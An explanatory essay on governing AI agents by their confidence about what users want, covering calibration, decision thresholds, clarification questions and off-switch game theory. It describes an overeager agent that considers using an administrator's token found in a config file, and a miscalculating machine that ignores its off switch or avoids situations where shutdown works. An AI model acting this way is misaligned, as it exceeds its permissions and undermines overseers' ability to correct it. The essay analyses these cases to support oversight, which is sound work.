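# Using an AI agent's confidence about what its user wants to decide what it may do

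## What intent confidence is and what it would control

An AI agent carries out tasks by choosing and using tools, such as file access, email or payments. Most current agents run on a large language model. They take requests in ordinary language and must interpret what the person wants before acting. Intent confidence is the probability that the agent, or a component monitoring it, assigns to that interpretation being correct. Some designers of agent systems want to use this number to control what the agent does. The agent would act when the number is high and ask the user when it is low, and a separate component may deny it the tool altogether.

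A user of a shared computing cluster types "cancel my job", meaning a program that is running or queued on the cluster's machines. The agent finds several jobs, picks the one with the closest name, and sends the command to delete it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this case, which it adapts from the company's log of incidents with its own agents.

The request is underspecified, meaning that it has several reasonable readings and the user would care which one the agent chose. Suppose the agent found three jobs the user might mean and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to train-7, 0.3 to train-7b and 0.1 to eval-7. If those numbers are right, deleting train-7 at once has a 40% chance of being a mistake, which could destroy days of computation. The severity of a mistake depends on the action's reversibility, which is how fully and how easily somebody can undo its effects.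 Instead of acting, the agent can ask the user which reading is right (clarification) or pass the decision to a person or a stricter check (escalation). A simple rule for choosing between these and acting is a threshold, a confidence level above which the agent goes ahead without asking.

Computer security has an older way of deciding what a program may do, called *access control*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this term in a way that includes granting or denying particular requests for information and computing services. NIST defines authorisation as the decision whether a subject, here the agent, gets access to an object such as a file or an application. For agents, a permission check often makes this decision. It is a component outside the agent that allows, blocks or escalates each action the agent proposes. Its miss rate is the share of unauthorised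 or dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks.

Conventional access control would probably not have stopped the wrong deletion. It checks the credential, the key or token that a program presents, and the agent's credential may well allow it to delete any of these jobs. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that standing permissions cover everything a program may ever do, while a single request justifies only part of it. For example, an agent may have the rights to read, export and delete records because different tasks need different rights, but a user's request to see last month's records justifies only reading them.

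Zhu and Wang, who built a prototype around this idea, distinguish three kinds of intent. Expressed intent is what the user's request says in a trusted message, which here means the three words about the job. Instructions inside an attachment or a web page do not count. Inferred intent is the system's interpretation of the request, for instance "stop train-7". Authorised intent is the part of the inferred request that standing rules and permissions allow. If the user's account may pause jobs but not delete them, only a pause is authorised, however good the interpretation. Zhu and Wang deliberately leave out the wish in the user's head, since no system can observe it, and base their definitions on the content of the request.

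### Two probabilities with one name

"Intent confidence" can refer to either of two quantities. The first is the probability that the system has interpreted the request correctly, and the second is confidence that a proposed action falls within what the user authorised. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that infer what a user wants from actions on the screen, uses the first. An evaluator scores each predicted intention, and the system acts only on those above a threshold. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), one person's draft proposal for an internet standard, comes close to the second. It has the agent attach to every action a number from 0 to 1 for its own confidence that the action is appropriate, and nobody verifies that number independently.

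An agent can be very confident about what its user wants even when she is unlikely to have authorised the action it is considering. Suppose the user adds that she means train-7, which raises the agent's confidence in its reading to nearly 1. The agent's delete command then fails because its token has expired, and in a configuration file it finds an administrator's token that would work. Using that token would let the agent do exactly what she wants, and its reading is as certain as before, but the probability that she authorised the use of somebody else's token is close to zero. Anthropic classes this behaviour as overeager: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. The company's permission check therefore has to establish whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to her goal.

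Elementary probability connects the two quantities. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be readings that exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, and let $a$ be a proposed action. Then

$$P(a \text{ is authorised}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i)\, A(a, r_i),$$

where $A(a, r_i)$ is 1 if the request under reading $r_i$, together with the standing rules, permits the action, and 0 if it does not. With the original three jobs, deleting train-7 gets 0.6. Looking up the start times of all three gets 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1, since it is acceptable whichever job the user meant. The borrowed token gets 0 on every reading. A threshold of 0.9 on confidence in the reading would hold up the harmless lookup and, once the user had named her job, wave the token through. The formula also assumes that the rules are clear. Where it is doubtful whether they cover a case, $A$ becomes a probability itself, and a better interpretation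 of the user's words does nothing to raise it.

### Success, risk and trust

Research on agents more often measures success confidence, the probability that a system assigns to completing a task correctly. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define it over the whole run of steps, as the probability that the run achieves its goal. The agent on the cluster could be 99% sure that its delete command will work and still delete the wrong job. When a test sets out the task clearly in advance, success confidence is almost no evidence of whether the agent can tell what people want. Lin and colleagues separate the sources of doubt for a practical reason, which is that an agent should respond to an ambiguous request by asking for clarification, but to a missing fact by looking it up or handing the matter over. The agent could not tell from one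 combined number which response is needed.

Risk is also distinct from confidence. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, defines risk as a combination of an outcome's probability, impact and exposure. High confidence that a harmful action will succeed increases the risk, while low confidence may be acceptable for a harmless draft. A system that uses confidence to decide what an agent may do therefore also needs to estimate the stakes.

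Some systems also keep a standing trust score for each agent. The one in *AgentCap* (2026) runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8. A normal outcome moves it 1% of the remaining distance towards 1, and an anomalous outcome cuts it by 30%. Three anomalies in a row take a new agent's score to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses its right to write data after the second and is moved to an isolated sandbox after the third. An agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes to regain 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the user's current request, so an agent with a spotless record can still be unsure which of three jobs the user means by "cancel my job".

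*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) further distinguishes reputation, which is the public record of an agent's reliability, from trust, which is the private threshold a delegator sets for a given task. It also warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which an organisation gave an AI practically the same authority however much the AI's stated confidence varied. That result follows from the set-up, which held the evidence and recommendations fixed while the stated confidence changed, so it is more an illustration of the difference between confidence and trust than evidence for it.

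### Whose intent counts

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) distinguish four sources of intent, of which the user is only one. Organisational intent consists of company policy, compliance duties and rules of acceptable use. Role intent covers the responsibilities and limits of the agent's function. Developer intent is the purpose that the agent's builders gave it through instructions and tools. User intent is the aim of the current request. Copty and colleagues rank the organisation above the role and the role above the developer. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but may not permit what the higher one forbids. User intent is outside this ranking. Because a request may be mistaken, out of scope or malicious, they test it against the other three sources.

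On the cluster, the company may forbid deletions on production machines, the agent may have the role of assistant to one research team, and its developers may have given it a delete tool for that team's queue. Within those limits, the agent follows the user's instructions. The owner of train-7b, who loses work if the agent guesses wrong, is not among the four and depends on the company's rules for protection.

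Whether intent comes from the user, the developer or the organisation changes what counts as a correct decision. If a user asks a travel-planning agent for marketing copy, the user's wish is clear, but an agent that declines still follows the intent that Copty and colleagues want to preserve. The source also changes what can be measured. Organisations and developers write down much of what they want in advance, so a reviewer can check an action against a text, though Copty and colleagues do not assume that those texts are complete or consistent with each other. Users express their wishes in a few words, often just before the agent acts, so a probability would be most useful for judging what the user wants.

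### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: 80 of them should turn out right. Formally,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence. For confidence in the reading, $\hat{Y}$ is the job the agent picked and $Y$ the job the user meant. For confidence in an action's authorisation, $\hat{Y}$ is the verdict "authorised" and $Y$ is the action's true status. High accuracy does not guarantee calibration. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, and its average confidence ran well above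 its accuracy, while the old network's matched.

No finite set of cases can test the formula at every value of $p$. Guo and colleagues therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

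with $n$ cases in all, $|B_m|$ of them in bin $m$, and acc and conf for the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose an agent interprets 100 requests as follows.

| Stated confidence | Requests | Read correctly | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.09. Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. It is the largest gap in any one bin, which here is 0.20.

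Discrimination is how well a score ranks right cases above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The agent in the table gets about 0.70.

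Suppose the agent instead reports a confidence of 0.67 for every request, because it read 67 of the 100 correctly. All the cases fall into one bin, where stated confidence equals observed frequency, so the ECE drops to 0. That looks like an improvement, but the AUROC drops to 0.5. The agent would ask about every request with a threshold of 0.8 and about none with a threshold of 0.6. Lin and colleagues make the same point about constant predictors in general. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a human example from an experiment in which people judged how likely cells were to be "blast" cells, and half of the cells were. Someone who always answered 50% would have no calibration error, but would also score 0 out of a possible 0.25 on resolution, the component that rewards telling cases apart.

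An engineer could remove the calibration error from the score in the table by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.3 instead of 0.5, without changing the ranking. No relabelling of this kind helps the constant score. Relabelling requires past requests with known right answers, as do all the correction methods that Guo and colleagues compare, and such answers are hard to get for intent.

An agent's confidence scores can also be well calibrated over a mixed set of actions and still be wrong where errors matter most. Höltgen (2026) observes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibrated predictions show how many events will occur but not which ones, which helps only someone who cares equally about each event. Suppose an agent gives 0.9 to each of 100 actions, of which 90 are file reads the user wants and ten are deletions the user doesn't want. The scores are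 perfectly calibrated, but all ten deletions go through. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated separately within each set of events of equal utility, the policy with the higher expected utility delivers the higher total utility. For an agent, this means testing calibration separately for deletions, payments and file reads.

### What a governing number has to do

A number is suitable for deciding what an agent may do only if people can measure and check it, and if acting on it improves decisions.

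A score labelled "confidence" or "intent" does not necessarily measure confidence about what the user wants. *AgentTrust* (2026), a permission check for tool calls, outputs a "confidence" that normally takes one of four fixed values. It is 0.97 after an alert about a chain of actions, 0.95 if the system finds both a risky pattern and a policy violation, 0.80 if it finds only one of these and 0.60 if it finds nothing. The designers ordered the values by the strength of the evidence but did not calibrate them, so 0.60 need not mean that the system is right 60% of the time. The "Intent Trust Score" in *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, multiplies the trustworthiness of a tool by the safety of what the tool is likely to return, so an agent could score very well even if it used a digitally signed tool to delete the wrong job.

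Checking is harder, and Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, doubt that anyone can do it fully. They distinguish whether an action would follow the rules from whether it would do what the user wanted. After a payment, anyone can look up whether it stayed under the budget. They argue that nobody can confirm what the user wanted in the same way, because nobody can observe the user's mind and later feedback is a noisy substitute. Zhu and Wang's definitions allow a more modest check against an independent specification of what the request covers. This check measures agreement with the specification, so its value depends on how good the specification is.

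*Act2Intention* gives a small example of how a confidence threshold can improve decisions, using models of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the system acted on every intention it predicted, 31% of them were right by the benchmark's semantic measure. With a threshold of 0.60, it acted on 40% of its predictions, and 39% of those were right. With a threshold of 0.80, it acted on 14%, and 44% of those were right. The score therefore helps separate right predictions from wrong ones, but it is far off as a probability, since fewer than half of the intentions above 0.80 were correct. Per 100 predictions, the threshold of 0.60 prevents about 45 wrong actions and gives up about 15 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong action does at least a third as much harm as a right one does good, which is doubtful for an unwanted restaurant suggestion but easily true of a deleted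 job.

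## The decision rule: when to act, ask or do nothing

An agent that has interpreted a request can act on its reading, ask the user what they meant, or do nothing. Decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, compares these options by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let $p$ be the agent's confidence that its reading is right, $V$ the value of doing what the user wanted, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and $c$ the loss from asking, including the user's time and the delay. Doing nothing has a value of zero. Assume that an agent that asks always then does what the user wanted.

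Acting gains $V$ with probability $p$ and loses $L$ with probability $1-p$. Asking gains $V$ for certain but costs $c$. The agent should therefore act without asking only when

$$pV - (1-p)L > V - c.$$

Adding $L$ to both sides and dividing by $V+L$ gives the threshold:

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{V+L}.$$

Doing nothing is the best choice only if the burden of asking outweighs the value of the task and $p$ is below $L/(V+L)$, the point at which acting breaks even.

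### How the stakes move the threshold

Suppose that cancelling the right job on the cluster is worth 10 and asking a question subtracts 1. If the jobs save their progress, the owner of a wrongly cancelled job only has to wait in the queue, a loss of, say, $L = 10$. The threshold is then $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$. If cancelling a job also erases the only copy of its results, the loss might be 990, and the threshold rises to $1 - 1/1000 = 0.999$.

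An agent with a calibrated confidence of 0.97 should stop a job without asking if the job saves its progress, because acting is worth 9.7 − 0.3 = 9.4 and asking is worth 9. It should ask before a cancellation that erases results, because acting is then worth 9.7 − 29.7 = −20. The request, the agent's reading of it and its confidence are the same in both cases, so no single confidence threshold suits both actions. An agent that used 0.95 everywhere would erase results at a confidence of 0.97, which is worth 29 less than asking. An agent that used 0.999 everywhere would ask before almost every harmless stop, which at a confidence of 0.98 is worth 0.6 less than acting.

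Reversibility enters the rule through $L$. Suppose somebody notices a mistake in time with probability $q$ and can then undo it at a cost $u$, while a mistake that nobody notices does lasting damage $D$. Then

$$L = qu + (1-q)D.$$

If the cluster keeps erased results in a holding folder for a week, $u$ might be 10 and $D$ still 990. With a 90% chance that the owner notices within the week, $L$ falls from 990 to 108 and the threshold from 0.999 to about 0.992. That is still far above 0.95, because there is a 10% chance that the owner notices too late to restore the results.

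### What overconfidence costs

The rule is only as reliable as the number $p$. Suppose an agent states 0.97 but is right 80% of the time. When the jobs save their progress, the agent acts because 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.95. It earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 per request, while asking would have earned 9. The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because with $p = 0.97$ it gives an expected 9.4 for acting.

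Underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence. A needless question loses at most $c$. An action that should have been a question loses $(1-p)(V+L) - c$, where $p$ is here the true share of right readings, and this loss grows with the stakes. Suppose an agent states 0.9995 before erasing results but is right only 99% of the time. Its expected gain from acting is 9.9 − 9.9 = 0, while asking would have gained 9. Yet a gap of about one percentage point would hardly show in an expected calibration error. A good average score on a calibration test is therefore weak support for letting the agent take actions with severe consequences without asking.

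### Permission as a limit on the options

The rule so far doesn't stop the agent from borrowing the administrator's token, because $p$ is only the agent's confidence about what the user wants. A designer could include the breach of permission in $L$, but a large enough $V$ would then outweigh it.

For this reason *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unasked, treats authorisation as a limit on the agent's options instead of a penalty to weigh against benefits. In its model the agent first discards every action that a verified record of permissions doesn't allow, and every action whose probability of a severe loss exceeds a set limit. It then compares the expected values of the remaining actions. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a revocation alters the record; the user's habits and her acceptance of earlier suggestions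 do not. An agent that lacks permission may still ask for it. The limit on severe losses depends on the agent's own probabilities, so overconfidence weakens that limit but doesn't affect the permission check.

### LookOut and the choice between silence, dialogue and action

The rule is much older than agents built on language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is about software in which either the person or the program can take the first step. Its main example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook that offers to open the calendar or draft an appointment. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates from the text how likely the user is to want this help. Horvitz initially trained the version he describes on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

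Horvitz assigns a utility to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't act, and the user has the goal or doesn't. Writing $A$ for action and $G$ for the goal, and setting the expected utilities of action and inaction equal, gives

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}.$$

The numerator is the harm of an unwanted action, and the second bracket in the denominator is the benefit of a wanted one. If inaction is valued at zero, the formula gives the same break-even point as before, $L/(V+L)$.

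He then adds dialogue as a third option, so the program stays silent below a lower threshold, acts above an upper one, and asks in between. Suppose opening the calendar gains $V = 10$ if the user wants it and loses $L = 10$ if she doesn't, and asking a question loses $c = 1$. A question gains $V$ only if she says yes, so it is worth $pV - c$. Asking is therefore better than silence when $p$ exceeds $c/V = 0.1$, and acting is better than asking when $p$ exceeds $1 - c/L = 0.9$. In the cluster example, with the same numbers, the agent should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.95, because the user certainly wants some job cancelled and even an answer that corrects the agent leads to something useful.

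Horvitz stresses that the thresholds change with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption then does more harm. It falls when her screen is large, because an unwanted window covers less of her work, and when she is in a hurry, because missing help then does more harm. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies a judgement about harms and benefits. He also lets LookOut do only part of a task. When it cannot identify the day of a meeting, it shows the whole week and leaves the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent on the cluster could pause a job instead of deleting it, which would lower $L$ without the agent having to ask a question. Horvitz's paper explains the reasoning behind LookOut but reports no comparison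 with other ways of setting the thresholds.

Tang and colleagues generalise his scheme to any finite list of options whose values change linearly with the probability of a need. The best option can change only at a probability where two options have equal value. They add that a fixed threshold on the probability alone may not be optimal, because two situations with the same probability can differ in how good the available help is or how risky it is to carry out. Staying silent can also be worth more than zero, since an agent that waits may learn more and act later.

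### Confidence bands in spoken dialogue systems

Telephone and voice systems routinely made the same choice, because speech recognition was often wrong. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) describes the common practice of dividing the recogniser's confidence score into bands, each with its own response. When a user says that she can see a red building, the system may accept this silently, repeat it in passing ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree?"), ask ("A red building?") or reject it and ask her to say it again. Designers typically set the boundaries between the bands by intuition.

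Skantze derived the thresholds from costs instead. He used 2,007 utterances from 16 people whom a system guided on foot through a simulated city. He measured cost in syllables because the total number of syllables in a dialogue best predicted how satisfied users were. The cost of a misunderstanding depended on what the system had misheard. A misheard landmark could make the system rule out the user's true position, while a misheard destination sent the user to the wrong place, which cost 262 syllables on average. The thresholds below come from putting his estimates into his cost formulas.

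| What the user says | Cost of a misunderstanding (syllables) | Reject below | Ask between | Accept silently above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 | 0.71 | never | 0.71 |
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 | 0.11 | 0.11 and 0.76 | 0.83 |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 | 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.96 | 0.96 |

When its confidence is between 0.76 and 0.83, the system should repeat the mailbox in passing. It should never ask about the two storeys, because the answer isn't useful enough to justify the extra speech.

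Two of Skantze's observations apply directly to agents. He warns against treating a recogniser's raw confidence score as a probability, although a designer may be able to derive one from it. He also found that when the system had heard correctly and asked for confirmation, users did not confirm 33% of the time, perhaps because they did not recognise a fragment such as "Red?" as a question. He had not yet tested his thresholds against the hand-set ones, and he expected the estimates to shift once a system used them, because the dialogues would change.

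In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) had earlier estimated the costs of misunderstandings and false rejections from the records of a conference-room booking system, and set a separate rejection threshold for each state of the dialogue. Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation*, documentation for designers of voice applications, describes a simpler commercial version, with a high and a low threshold for deciding whether to accept, confirm or reject a result. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation* also calls for confirming irreversible operations such as "buy now", which roughly accounts for $L$ without estimating it.

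### What a question is worth

Questions rarely settle everything. Decision theorists call the improvement that an answer brings to the agent's next decision the *value of information*. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ it is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, \max_a EU(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_a EU(a),$$

where $EU$ is the expected utility of an action $a$. The agent should ask if this exceeds $c$. With the original probabilities of 0.6 for train-7, 0.3 for train-7b and 0.1 for eval-7, and with jobs that save their progress, acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Suppose the agent may ask only "Do you mean train-7?" A yes makes the action worth 10. After a no, train-7b has a probability of 0.75 and cancelling it is worth 5. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the question is worth 6 before its cost. "Which of the three?" would be worth 8. A question whose answer could not change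 the agent's choice would be worth nothing, however much the agent learned from it.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. The model states a probability for each possible intention, simulates the user's answers to each candidate question and estimates the probabilities again after each answer. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds its cost. Dong and colleagues compared this method with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, agents that asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold, and agents that never asked. In one test the agent had to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal. These are the results for Gemini:

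| Cost per question | Best alternative after tuning | Its reward | Reward with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The best strategy changes with the penalty for asking a question, as the formula predicts, so a designer who had settled on a threshold of 0.9 would have had to retune the agent. Dong and colleagues call confidence thresholds effective but brittle for this reason. They report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It fell short at the two highest penalties in the table, and at 0.20 an agent that never asked would have done better. That should not happen on average if the probabilities are accurate, because the agent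 asks only when the expected net gain is positive. Either the model's estimates were wrong or the test was unlucky. The models were reasonably calibrated about animals and less so about diseases.

An animal or a disease is also a fact and not a wish, so this test provides little evidence about an agent's confidence in what its user wants. Two closer tasks are predicting which flight a user would prefer and shopping from instructions after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour. The method did well on these too, though the right answer was a preference or a product that the researchers already had on record.

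The burden of a question is hard to quantify. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty and acknowledge that this simplifies the effort people make. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison between asking and acting but bases the penalty on length. Messages within a word budget carry no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises until a message reaches twice the budget.

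### The off-switch game

The same arithmetic gives a machine a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose objective is a human's utility, but which is uncertain what that utility is. The robot has one possible action, worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or press the off switch.

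A rational human who knows $U$ lets the robot proceed exactly when the action is good for her. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, and this can never be worse on average than the robot's own best choice:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the robot's incentive to allow itself to be switched off. It equals

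$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

If the action is worth 10 with probability 0.97 and −10 otherwise, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.7, so $\Delta$, the gain from waiting, is 0.3. If a mistake is worth −990 instead, the robot's best choice on its own is to switch itself off for 0. Waiting is still worth 9.7, so $\Delta$ is 9.7. The robot has reason to wait even at high confidence because the human's decision gives it information about $U$. If it treated her decision as random, it would have no reason to wait.

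Waiting carries no penalty in this game. If it carried a penalty of 1, that would outweigh its advantage of 0.3, and the robot should act. This agrees with the upper threshold of 0.9 in the LookOut example, where the user could likewise only accept or decline.

### When the reason to defer disappears

As the robot becomes certain of $U$, $\Delta$ shrinks to zero. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for a rational human. If the human might choose wrongly, the robot does better by ignoring her.

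Human error matters for an uncertain robot too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. In a simplified version of their model, the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ whatever the stakes, and the robot believes its action is right with probability $p$. If a right action gains 10 and a wrong one loses 10, the robot expects waiting to beat acting by $10(1-p-e)$. A robot with a confidence of 0.97 therefore defers only to a human who errs less than 3% of the time. Suppose that this robot is actually right 80% of the time and the human errs 5% of the time. Its overconfidence makes it act without waiting for her, which gains 6 on average. Waiting would have gained 7.5.

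Their own version has a human who errs more often when little depends on the decision. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow $U$. The second is the expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary distributions of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where a person signals her preference and the robot learns from the signal, some uncertainty is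 again necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone if she is not fully rational.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, which is a reason to calibrate an agent's confidence rather than minimize it.

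Their game also assumes that the human knows what the action would do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that always deferring can still be optimal if the robot's observations add nothing to the human's. This guarantee often doesn't cover an agent on the cluster, because the agent has read logs and configuration files that the user hasn't.

### When the agent's model of the user is wrong

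An agent can be suitably uncertain about what its user wants and still consider the wrong possibilities. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human values. If the human sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying.

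In their simulations, Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong list of the features that matter to the human. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that obeyed blindly. A robot with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blind obedience. Suppose a user tells her agent to keep an old, failed job because a colleague is studying the failure. If the agent's model of her wishes includes only speed and cost, no weighting of the two makes the order sensible, so the agent may treat it as a mistake. It would be confident because its model leaves out the true explanation. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for an initial period and check how often its own inference would have led it to follow a first order. If that share is well below one, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying.

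Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, takes the objection further. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals while helping her. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign in the machine's reward function. In half of those cases, 5% overall, the machine takes an action worth −50 to the human because it calculates the action's value as 54. That contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, her expected value is negative whatever she does. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the machine wrongly calculates that carrying on is better.

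If the designers instead build in a shutdown that the machine must follow, the human can choose a strategy that earns 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails too if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey concludes that safety should rest on weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly, rather than on all of a machine's beliefs and goals being right. The same reasoning supports a permission check outside the agent, provided the agent cannot get around it.

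### What the rule takes for granted

The rule works only if the agent's list of readings includes the right one and its probabilities are calibrated. Calibration presupposes that somebody can establish what the user wanted, which Bhatia and Neuman dispute. Somebody also has to estimate $V$, $L$ and $c$. An agent that estimates $L$ at 10 when it is 990 makes the same harmful mistake as an overconfident agent, even if its $p$ is perfect.

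The other assumption is that the user's answer is reliable. Suppose answers are right with probability $r$ and the agent follows them. Asking is then worth $rV - (1-r)L - c$. With $r = 0.98$, asking before stopping a job that saves its progress is still worth 8.6, but asking before erasing results is worth −11, so doing nothing would be better.

An agent can do better by combining the user's answer with its own confidence. Suppose the agent reads the user's wishes correctly 97% of the time, asks "Cancel train-7 and erase its results?", and goes ahead only after a yes. If the user's errors are independent of the agent's, asking first is worth 9.5 − 0.6 − 1 = 7.9. If the user says yes to whatever the agent proposes, asking first is worth −21, worse than erasing the results without asking.

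## Whether confidence about intent can be checked

The decision rule works only if someone can check afterwards how often the agent understood its users correctly. Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can check this. Their position paper has no experiment, but it contains the strongest objection to governing agents by intent confidence.

A receipt can show that a flight stayed within a traveller's budget, but no similar record shows whether she wanted that flight. Developers can ask for her feedback, but Bhatia and Neuman object that feedback measures what people tolerate and is influenced by how things turned out. A traveller who wanted the morning flight may accept the afternoon one because changing it is a nuisance. Another who did want the afternoon flight may insist that she never did after the airline cancels it.

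This leads to what they call the calibration paradox. To set a threshold, a developer must compare stated confidence with outcomes, but the recorded outcomes are only a proxy for whether the agent did what the user wanted. Suppose an agent states 0.97 for each of 1,000 actions and users object to 30 of them. The agent looks perfectly calibrated. But if another 30 actions were wrong and users didn't notice or didn't bother to object, the agent was right only 94% of the time. With the values from the cluster example (10 for cancelling the right job, −10 for cancelling the wrong one and −1 for asking a question), acting is then worth 8.8 and asking 9. The agent should have asked every time, although acting appeared to be worth 9.4 based on the recorded objections.

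The paradox rests partly on the fact that a user's wish can't be observed. That difficulty is common in measurement, and a proxy with known errors is still useful. The developer could interview a random sample of the 970 people who stayed silent, find that about 3% of them had got the wrong thing, and correct 0.97 to 0.94. The correction would be approximate, because interviews share some of the biases of other feedback. Bhatia and Neuman also claim that intent has no formal definition, so nothing could count as a definitive match. This is a more serious problem, and it affects their own proposal too, because a probability needs a defined event. Anyone who wants an intent score must first choose a definition of being right, such as agreement with a written specification, and then ask how far that definition departs from what people want.

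### Separate reports for rules and intent

Bhatia and Neuman recommend that a system report two results for each action: a pass or fail on the rules, and an intent score labelled as an estimate. They want developers to stop calling intent "verified". Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google that cryptographically ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. They consider the engineering sound, since the cryptography covers the amount, the merchant and the time window, and is not presented as enforcing open-ended instructions. But they fear the name will persuade auditors and users that the harder problem of enforcing such instructions has been solved.

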